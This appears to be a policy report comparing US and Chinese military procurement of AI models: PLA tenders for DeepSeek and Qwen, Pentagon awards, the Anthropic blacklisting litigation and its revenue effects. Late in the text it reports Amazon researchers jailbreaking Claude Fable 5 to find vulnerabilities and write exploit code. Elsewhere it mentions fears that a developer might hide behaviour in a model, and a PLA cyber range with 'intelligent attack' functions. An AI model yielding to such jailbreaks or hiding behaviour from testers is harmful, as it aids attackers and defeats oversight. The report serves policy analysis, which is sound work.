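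In April 2026, Georgetown researchers McFaul and Bresnick described newer requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In August 2025, a PLA unit sought a DeepSeek model to translate, write documents, and analyze flight paths and images. A unit in Anhui province requested a cyber training range that would connect to DeepSeek and other large models, with functions including "intelligent attack".

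Claims about finished products need more caution. In February 2025, the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek and could drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and the system's speed is little evidence of the quality of its plans.

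Chinese military researchers disagree about how useful the models are. Some value DeepSeek because it needs relatively little computing power and runs on Huawei's chips. Others, according to Jamestown, have found that it sometimes recommends assigning targets too aggressively and that its performance fluctuates when networks are under stress.

Private companies won most of the contracts that Jamestown found for building DeepSeek into military tools. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a computer maker whose machines mostly use Huawei processors. Its defence contracts are all for AI hardware and are worth tens of millions of yuan (10 million yuan is about $1.4 million). At least some of the money in "DeepSeek" procurement therefore goes to the server maker and Huawei. Neither Jamestown nor Reuters reports a contract that DeepSeek itself won.

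### Why military use does not show that the developer helped

A military can use an open-weights model by hiring a contractor, called an integrator, which installs the weights on its own servers, trains the model further on military documents and connects it to a unit's databases. The unit then runs the system on a closed network. A developer such as DeepSeek might never learn that a military was using its model.

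In a May 2025 request described by McFaul and Bresnick, a PLA laboratory sought sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which are under American export controls, to run DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B for research on electromagnetic and infrared signals. The request shows how little a PLA unit needs from a model's developer, since the laboratory had to find a seller for the chips but could download the models.

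The PLA has used American models in the same way. *Artificial Eyes*, a report by the cybersecurity company Recorded Future, describes a June 2024 study in which researchers from the PLA's Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities adapted Meta's Llama 13B for military intelligence work. Meta's usage policy forbade military applications, but this made no practical difference once the weights were public. DeepSeek-70B was probably a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained further, so the laboratory that wanted the H100s may have been planning to use an American model too.

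A tender that names DeepSeek or Qwen does not show that Chinese law forced the developer to do anything, just as the Llama study does not show that Beijing compelled Meta to help or that Meta volunteered. Alibaba could not supervise everyone who uses Qwen. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on the sharing platform Hugging Face.

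The number of tenders is also a poor guide to which company is closer to the military. Among the tenders Reuters saw, DeepSeek appeared in twelve times as many as Qwen, but it was the most talked-about Chinese model of 2025. The same pattern would have appeared if PLA units had chosen models by reputation.

None of this shows that DeepSeek has avoided working with China's military, because secret help would not appear in public tenders. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, and would probably continue. American officials may have intelligence to support this claim, but the statement included no evidence, and DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions. If DeepSeek did help willingly, its case does not show what China's intelligence law can compel companies to do.

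Better evidence of involvement would be a contract naming DeepSeek as the supplier, an unreleased DeepSeek model in a military system, or company engineers working with a PLA unit. Recorded Future found a Chinese defence contractor that says it gave the PLA an intelligence model based on DeepSeek, but this only shows again that an integrator can build such a system itself. Contractors also have an incentive to exaggerate what they have sold.

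McFaul and Bresnick point out that the PLA benefits from China's commercial AI whether or not the developers cooperate. But only developers that cooperate get revenue, and perhaps useful feedback, from the PLA.

### American awards and the classified networks

Frontier AI firms appear by name in American procurement records. In June 2025 OpenAI received a Pentagon agreement to prototype AI systems, with a stated value of $200 million. On 14 July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). OpenAI's award appears to be the June agreement announced a second time, in which case the combined ceiling was $800 million rather than $1 billion.

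These ceilings are maximums, and the government may obligate, or legally commit to pay, much less. When OpenAI got its agreement, the Pentagon obligated $1,999,998, or 1% of the ceiling, according to the contract database HigherGov. It may have added much more later, since the work was due to continue until July 2026. US Cyber Command gave OpenAI a separate one-year agreement for $3.5 million in October 2025. HigherGov lists the full amount as obligated, so this less-noticed contract started with more committed money than the Pentagon one.

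Ceilings have also become a worse guide to spending across the federal government. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* compares obligations for AI with the potential value of awards. In 2022, agencies had obligated $261 million of a potential $355 million, or 74%. By 2026, they had obligated $7.2 billion of a potential $91.8 billion, or 8%.

Some military revenue reaches developers indirectly. CDAO also offered AI models to staff through Ask Sage, a platform used by the Army, and through the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) notes that Claude was already running on classified networks as part of Palantir's Maven toolkit. A search for contracts in Anthropic's name would miss whatever Palantir paid it. The American military uses integrators as well, but Anthropic had to agree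 to this arrangement because Claude's weights are not public.

The Pentagon made further agreements in 2026 to put AI on its classified networks. It reached terms with xAI and OpenAI in February, and on 1 May it announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the startup Reflection. Of these, only SpaceX, OpenAI and Google develop frontier models. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly provide the computing infrastructure, and Reflection had not yet released a model to the public.

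The announced agreements permit the use of the companies' AI on networks for secret and more highly classified data, but Breaking Defense reported that some of the companies were still finalising their contracts. The Pentagon did not disclose how much it was paying them, if anything.

The Defense Department did not publish the terms of its agreements with the eight companies. In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (Warren (2026)) complained that the department had revealed little about the agreements except that they allow "lawful operational use". She asked whether all eight companies had signed the same language and whether any had obtained limits that the Pentagon refused to give Anthropic. The answers would matter for comparing the firms, because if Google won a restriction that Anthropic could not get, the two did not face the same choice.

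OpenAI, at least, seems to have accepted a broader duty than it started with. When it announced the first contract in 2025, it said every use had to be consistent with its own usage policies. An agreement for all lawful uses need not include that limit, but it is unclear how much OpenAI gave up without seeing the agreement's text.

The Pentagon's choice of eight suppliers also reduces the advantage each gains over the others. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Since OpenAI, Google and xAI all have agreements, an agreement mainly puts rivals without one at a disadvantage.

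The Pentagon appears to have many AI users, but most of the available figures point to light use per person. According to the Pentagon statement that Warren quotes, more than 1.3 million employees generated "tens of millions of prompts" in five months, or about 3 to 14 prompts per person per month. They also deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents, which could do much more work per prompt, so the prompt count may understate use.

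### Military revenue as a share of the total

OpenAI is the easiest firm to assess. Its run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $10 billion in June 2025, according to BusinessWorld's *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract*. If the Pentagon had paid the full $200 million within a year, that would have been 2% of the run rate. The $2 million it obligated at the start was 0.02%. With the Cyber Command agreement, the known commitments come to $5.5 million, or about 0.06%. OpenAI was growing fast, so these amounts would be smaller shares of its later revenue.

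Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $5 billion in August 2025, so its award, with a ceiling of $200 million, was worth at most 4% of that. The same ceiling was about 0.06% of the 2024 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which was about $350 billion, though Google also sells cloud computing to the Pentagon. xAI was much smaller and did not publish regular accounts. If it was earning $500 million a year, the full award would have equalled 40% of its revenue.

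| Buyer and supplier | Headline value | Known commitment | Headline value as a share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon and OpenAI, June 2025 | $200 million ceiling | $2 million at award | 2% |
| US Cyber Command and OpenAI, October 2025 | $3.5 million | $3.5 million | 0.04% |
| Pentagon and Anthropic, July 2025 | $200 million ceiling | None stated at announcement | 4% |
| Pentagon and Google, July 2025 | $200 million ceiling | None stated at announcement | 0.06% |
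| Pentagon and xAI, July 2025 | $200 million ceiling | None stated at announcement | Unknown, possibly large |
| Pentagon and eight firms, May 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Unknown |
| PLA and 243 nontraditional vendors, 2023–2024 | $100.8 million in contract prices | Payments not public | Unknown, probably large for some small vendors |

Only rough limits are possible for the Chinese firms. At the average contract price for a nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital's 20 contracts would have been worth about $3.4 million over two years. Alibaba had revenue of about $137 billion in the year to March 2025, and even if it had received all the money that went to nontraditional vendors, the annual amount would have been less than 0.04% of that.

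Secret contracts could be much larger than the public ones. For military sales to reach 1% of Alibaba's revenue, the PLA would have to buy about $1.4 billion from it each year, five times the annual value of all the public AI awards in the Georgetown data. The PLA could afford that with its budget of several hundred billion dollars, but the public records contain no evidence of purchases on that scale.

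The gap between ceilings and payments also affects whether a military tie is worth having. Suppose OpenAI earned half of its $10 billion abroad. By the simple break-even test, which leaves out spillovers and profit margins, an extra $200 million a year from the Pentagon would offset a 4% loss of that foreign revenue. An extra $5.5 million would offset a 0.11% loss.

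## What happened to Anthropic after it refused the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's 2025 Pentagon award was worth up to $200 million over two years. Losing it would by itself have little effect on the company's revenue, since $100 million a year was only 0.7% of its annualized revenue in February 2026. But the government also tried to cut Anthropic off from civilian agencies and from every business that sells to the military, which put far more revenue at risk. The dispute is the best available natural experiment on what happens when an AI company refuses military terms, though it covers only one firm.

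### The two uses Anthropic would not permit

Anthropic had been a willing military supplier. According to the August 2026 judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had access to a dedicated version called Claude Gov. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms allowed Pentagon users to use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations.

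In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept the "any lawful use" clause. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons and surveillance for different reasons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet run autonomous weapons reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. Better models could remove that objection. The objection to surveillance was also partly about reliability, but mostly about gaps in the law, which better models would not fill. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

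Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, traded draft contract language by email from December 2025 until 4 March 2026. The press reported on the disagreement in January and February. Some customers may therefore have reacted before the government acted, so the experiment's "before" period may already include some effects of the dispute.

### From the February ultimatum to the courts

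On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February for the company to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Claude could hardly be both too dangerous for the military to use and too important to do without, though both threats make sense as bargaining.

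Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed formal determinations under two statutes on 3 March. The following morning Michael sent Amodei another draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

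Civilian agencies acted before the paperwork was complete. The personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and within a week the Treasury had removed it and the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended access. The National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders.

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because each statute has its own route for challenges. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked the president's order, the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic and one of the two designations. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from switching suppliers.

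On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the judges still accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm.

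Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two to one on 25 September, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court probably will rehear it, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive, but three cases are a small sample.

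The severity of the penalty changed a lot over these months:

| Period in 2026 | Civilian agencies | Contractors' non-military business with Anthropic | Pentagon systems and contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February to 26 March | Ordered to stop using Claude | Banned by Hegseth's announcement | Excluded |
| 26 March to 27 August | Ban blocked | Ban blocked | Still excluded under the second statute |
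| From 27 August | Ban struck down for most agencies | Ban struck down | Still excluded; upheld on 25 September |

The full penalty therefore lasted 27 days. Later measurements reflect a narrower exclusion, plus any fear that remained from the first month.

### The case for the Pentagon

The Pentagon's best argument is that commanders must be able to rely on a tool during an operation. The appeals majority took this seriously. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing missions to fail.

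Judge Gregory Katsas gave three supporting facts in the majority opinion, which is available through the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. First, Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude as well as writing them into contracts. Second, those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Third, a recent dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure what it could rely on.

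Contractors build Claude into products they sell to the military, so the Pentagon could not remove the risk just by not buying from Anthropic directly. Judges are badly placed to decide how much unpredictability an army should tolerate. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the president and the defence secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

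Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but a supplier of critical AI should not keep control over lawful military uses. Thayer works for a pro-Trump think tank and filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. Still, many people who dislike how Hegseth behaved would probably agree with the principle.

### The case for Anthropic

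Anthropic's best reply is that the Pentagon could have stopped using Claude, with Anthropic's help. The only written justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael. Lin found nothing in the record about which milder measures the Pentagon had considered.

The litigation also undermined parts of the memorandum. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. But a deployed Claude model does not change, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or switch it off. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it in operations. The government eventually conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The best-documented refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version, not the one built for national security users.

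The government then fell back on a subtler concern, that Anthropic might secretly build its moral views into a model before delivering it. This concern is reasonable, since tests can miss hidden behaviour. But OpenAI or Google could do the same, and signing the "any lawful use" clause would not prevent it. If the government believed this was the real danger, it is odd that it was still trying to close a contract with Anthropic on 4 March and later discussed using the company's newer Mythos model. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos by April.

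Judge Karen Henderson based her dissent on Anthropic's lack of hostile intent. At the May hearing she said of Anthropic, "I do not see any evidence of maliciousness", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

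On the smaller issue of notice, the majority held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of its exclusion and the reasons for it. But Anthropic (2026) said in its brief to that court that it did not receive a determination dated 3 March until 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

### Was the penalty for refusing or for speaking?

The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. If the government punished Anthropic for refusing, every supplier that limits military use faces the same risk. If it punished Anthropic for its public criticism, a firm that refused quietly might lose only the contract.

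Judge Katsas thought the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company refused its terms. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces his reasoning. The Pentagon gave Anthropic an award even though the company had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and it kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026. It acted only after Amodei rejected the clause for the last time. All three appeals judges also described the refusal as the impetus for the designation in their April order, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

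Lin looked at much the same sequence and concluded that Anthropic's speech was the cause. The company's two restrictions had been in place for two years, during which officials praised Claude and gave the company a high security clearance. The record contains no mention of a supply chain risk before the argument became public. Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

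These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the courts were judging different actions. Katsas ruled only on the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which a failed contract negotiation explains fairly well. Lin also had to explain why the Treasury had to drop Claude and why a defence contractor could not use it for payroll. A disagreement over autonomous weapons doesn't explain either restriction. Most likely, Anthropic lost its Pentagon business because it refused the terms, and the other measures followed because it refused publicly.

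In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes any American firm to punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

### What the exclusion cost

Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, gave the largest estimate of the losses. In a court declaration, he forecast that the full set of penalties would reduce revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by "50–100 percent", and the company's total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

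There are two strong reasons to think this forecast is too high. Anthropic was asking a court for urgent relief, so it had a strong incentive to describe the damage as severe. The forecast also assumed that the company would lose all business with federal agencies and defence contractors, which the March injunction prevented. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic says the designation "has cost it billions of dollars". But the August judgment records the billions only as a loss Anthropic feared, so they should not be counted as money already lost.

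Individual deals are better evidence. One Anthropic partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The FDA is a civilian agency, so the loss came from the president's wider order rather than from the Pentagon contract. More than a hundred business customers and some investors told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it.

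Anthropic's commercial chief, Paul Smith, told the court in March that one financial company had paused talks on a $15 million deal, and that two others would not sign deals worth a combined $80 million unless they could cancel at will. The three deals total $95 million, close to the most the Pentagon award could have paid in a year. But the paused deal may still close, and the other two customers may never cancel. Anthropic also chose which examples to give. Lin called many of the facts about harm "undisputed", meaning the government had not contested them, but they were not necessarily audited.

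Trade associations whose members sell to the government told Lin that companies had ended contracts and frozen partnerships. These groups are also interested parties, though they mainly wanted to protect their members from similar treatment.

The two courts seem to disagree about the scale of the harm, but both could be right. Lin found that the government's actions as a whole, including the ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic, threatened to "cripple" the company. The D.C. Circuit called the financial risk "relatively contained", but it wrote in April, after Lin had blocked the most dangerous of those actions.

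The most dangerous part of Hegseth's announcement was probably its threat to Anthropic's supply of computing power. Anthropic depends for this on Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which all do business with the US military. Read literally, the announcement would have forbidden them to rent or sell it any. A frontier developer could not survive that, though it could survive losing a few hundred million dollars of sales. Amazon, Google and Microsoft did not read the announcement that way, and said in early March that they would keep offering Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. The injunction removed the threat three weeks later.

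### How much work the Pentagon moved

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department's components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, by 1 September. According to the Clearinghouse, the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude. The injunction did not require the department to stop.

However, an order to remove software is a poor measure of how much work moved to other products, because a unit that used Claude once a month and a unit that depended on it daily would each count as one removal. Some of the military's use of Claude also went through Palantir's Maven system, so replacing Claude there meant rebuilding another company's product.

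Contractors may also have gone further than the law required. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) reports that lawyers advised military AI contractors on the dispute in the weeks before the injunction, and that Lin cited this advice in her ruling. After the September appeal decision, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

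For many contractors, dropping Claude would be sensible even if the law let them keep using it. Suppose a contractor earns $500 million a year from the Pentagon and saves $1 million a year by using Claude instead of the next best model. Even a 0.2% chance of losing its military business over a mistake would cancel the saving. Anthropic can therefore lose customers who are legally free to stay because of the designation, and no court order can fully prevent that.

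### What the share prospectus warned

Anthropic published the prospectus for its planned share sale on 26 October. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus warns the fight with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases, decide against them, or demand extra protection in their contracts. The two financial companies had asked for such protection in March.

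Anthropic's warnings extend beyond the Pentagon. *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the company says government actions and attitudes could cause lost revenue and disruption. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a warning that the company's position on safety could bring "disproportionate regulatory action".

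These passages are weak evidence of actual damage. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) points out that companies, especially government contractors, routinely warn investors about policy changes. Investors can sue a company for leaving out a risk, but rarely for listing one that never happened, so prospectuses list many. Nolan counts about 94 pages of risks in Anthropic's.

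Anthropic had reason to make the harm look large in court in March, but in October it was selling shares and had reason to look healthy, subject to its duty to disclose. Its continued concern about customers holding back therefore deserves a little more weight than the same statement in a lawsuit, even though Anthropic gave no amount.

### App downloads and consumer support

The refusal also brought Anthropic publicity. On 28 February, the day after the government's announcements, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. The analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that Claude's US downloads rose 37% on 27 February and another 51% on the 28th, which would mean they roughly doubled in two days.

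Sensor Tower also estimated that the number of Americans uninstalling ChatGPT rose 295% in a day after OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement. Few people delete an app on a normal day, so even four times as many may be a small share of ChatGPT's users. Deleting the app doesn't cancel a subscription.

Anthropic said at the time that its free users had grown by more than 60% since January and that its paying subscribers had more than doubled during the year. Both figures include several weeks of growth from before the refusal.

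The surge could still have made up for the lost award. At $20 a month, about 417,000 new subscribers who stayed for a year would bring in $100 million. But most of Anthropic's revenue comes from companies, and those were the customers asking whether it was safe to be associated with Anthropic.

### Revenue before and after

Anthropic's overall growth is much larger than any of these amounts. The company said its revenue run rate was $14 billion in mid-February and above $30 billion in early April. OpenAI said at the end of March that its revenue was $2 billion a month, a run rate of $24 billion. Google does not publish revenue for its Gemini models, and the closest substitute is the revenue of its cloud division, which sells many products besides AI.

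| Company | End of 2025 | Mid-February 2026 | End of March or early April 2026 | Growth since end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $9 billion | $14 billion | Above $30 billion | More than 230% |
| OpenAI | Above $20 billion | Not comparable | About $24 billion | Up to 20% |
| Google Cloud (all products) | About $71 billion | Not comparable | About $80 billion | About 13% |

(The Google figures are quarterly revenue multiplied by four, for the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026.)

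All of these numbers come from the companies themselves. Google reports cloud revenue in its regular accounts, while Anthropic and OpenAI had no public accounts at the time and chose when to announce a figure. Anthropic also counts the full price of Claude sold through Amazon's and Google's clouds, whereas OpenAI counts only its share of some sales through Microsoft, which makes Anthropic look bigger relative to OpenAI. This difference matters less for growth rates, as long as neither company changed its method.

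### What OpenAI and others gained

Within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, OpenAI announced an agreement to do classified work for the Pentagon. Anthropic had been the first frontier developer with a model on classified networks, but by May its three main American rivals had agreements to put their models on those networks and Anthropic had no such agreement.

OpenAI said that its agreement protected the same two principles that Anthropic had insisted on. The excerpt it published allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon can change that limit by changing its policy, whereas Anthropic had wanted a limit that the Pentagon could not change by itself. After criticism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked rushed, and the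 company added wording against intentional surveillance of Americans.

In an internal memorandum, Amodei dismissed the protections in OpenAI's contract as "safety theater", though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge. OpenAI released only part of the contract, so it may have obtained more in negotiation than Anthropic believed.

OpenAI, Google and xAI probably gained little money directly. If they had divided all of Anthropic's award equally, each would have received at most $33 million a year, about 0.14% of OpenAI's revenue run rate. They could gain more from any contractors that dropped Claude and needed a replacement, as the partner serving the Food and Drug Administration did. OpenAI may also gain from learning how the military uses its models on classified work. None of the companies has shown how much it gained in either way.

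Accepting the terms also gave a firm some safety. Each firm that accepted made it easier for the Pentagon to punish Anthropic for refusing. If all four developers had refused, the Pentagon could not have told Amodei, as Hegseth did, that it "had many other vendors to choose from". It would have needed at least one of them, and excluding all four would have been very damaging.

### Why fast growth does not mean the penalty was free

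A simple before-and-after comparison with rivals can't isolate the designation's effect on Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic's run rate rose by at least $16 billion between mid-February and early April, while OpenAI's rose by a few billion at most since the new year. If the designation were the only difference between them, a government ban would add more than $10 billion a year to the targeted company's revenue, which is absurd.

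The obvious alternative explanation is Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Its annualized revenue was $2.5 billion in February, more than double the figure at the start of the year. That increase, in about six weeks, was over twelve times the annual value of the Pentagon award. Anthropic also released two new models in February. Businesses were buying Claude because it could write software, and most had no military contracts to protect.

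Comparing Anthropic with its own earlier growth is only slightly useful for measuring the effect of the refusal. If its run rate had kept growing at the pace of early 2026, it would have reached about $24 billion by early April, but it passed $30 billion. That projection is imprecise because it starts from a rounded figure. The "about $9 billion" reported for the end of 2025 could be anything from $8.5 billion to $9.5 billion, which puts the projection anywhere from $22.6 billion to $25.9 billion. A loss of $1 billion a year would be undetectable in this comparison, even though it would be ten times the annual value of the award.

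A company can also lose many customers while it grows. Suppose that defence contractors made up $1 billion of Anthropic's $14 billion run rate in February (the true figure is not public). If their spending had grown as fast as the total, it would have reached $2.1 billion by April. If it had instead fallen by half, to $0.5 billion, Anthropic's run rate would have been $1.6 billion lower but would still have more than doubled.

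The full penalty was in force only briefly, so the April figure is even less informative about what a year of the original orders would have done. Businesses often take months to replace a supplier that they have built into their own software. Many would still have been waiting for their lawyers' advice when Lin issued the injunction, and after that they no longer had to choose.

Anthropic may also have been able to sell other customers the computing capacity that the government stopped using. In late March it tightened usage limits at busy times of day, which suggests that it had more demand than computing power. A firm in that position loses little when a customer leaves, because other customers will buy the freed capacity. The same penalty would hurt a firm with idle chips and slower sales much more.

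Some customers admired Anthropic for refusing, while others were frightened because the government punished it. These reactions overlapped in time, so the revenue figures reflect both effects. Separating them would require a comparable firm that refused publicly and wasn't punished, and there wasn't one.

The most useful evidence would be a monthly comparison of Anthropic's sales to military contractors with its sales to similar companies without military business. Both groups could buy the same improving product, so the boom in coding would affect them about equally, and a gap that opened after 27 February would be a fair estimate of what the penalty cost Anthropic. The comparison would have to stop in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's restrictions on Claude Fable 5 also began to affect sales.

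| Evidence | Figure | Who supplied it | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast loss of 2026 revenue | "Multiple billions" | Anthropic, in court | An upper range if the full penalties had lasted |
| Deals paused or in doubt in March | $95 million | Anthropic, in court | Showing that fear reached civilian customers |
| Worried business customers | Over 100 | Anthropic, in court | The spread of concern, not the money lost |
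| Rise in Claude downloads | Roughly doubled in two days | Sensor Tower, an outside estimate | Short-run consumer reaction |
| Run rate, February to April | $14 billion to above $30 billion | Anthropic | Ruling out a collapse in sales |
| Rivals' gains from classified work | Undisclosed | Nobody | Nothing yet |

The evidence shows that refusing the Pentagon's terms did not cripple Anthropic. A firm whose product businesses badly want can refuse military terms and keep growing, at least where a court can block the broadest penalties within a month. A weaker firm, or one without such a court, should not expect the same result.

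## When governments restrict their own AI firms

On 12 June 2026, while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the company's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic then withdrew both models for all users. Commerce's power to block sales is more dangerous to Anthropic than the Pentagon's decision to stop buying, because the company earns most of its money from private customers. The Chinese government has pressured its own AI firms over the chips they buy, has reportedly limited their researchers' travel, and has forced Meta to give up a startup it had already bought.

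### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released the two models, which share one underlying system, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards against use for hacking, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. A source close to the company, quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that nobody objected.

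On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had "jailbroken" Fable 5, meaning they had found a way to prompt it past its safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of the next few hours differ. Officials told Axios that they spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. Anthropic's side says the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) recounts the version that David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, gave under his own name. Sacks said the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the order after Amodei refused. Amodei argued on those calls that the flaw was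 narrow, which officials could easily have heard as a refusal.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. and covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own employees. Export rules treat permanent residents like citizens, so a French engineer in Boston could have kept using Fable 5 with a green card but not with a temporary work visa. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' citizenship or residency status in real time, so it switched off the affected models for everybody that night. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

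Business customers would have had the same difficulty. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that a company would have to check its foreign staff and any internal tool that sends requests to the model automatically.

### How serious was the flaw?

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks described this as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon".

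Anthropic tested the claim on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could write the exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it named the models, and anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the tests.

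Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, said the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter urging the government to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Many of them use models like Fable 5 to find flaws in their own software, so they had an interest in getting it back, but they are also the people best able to judge the finding.

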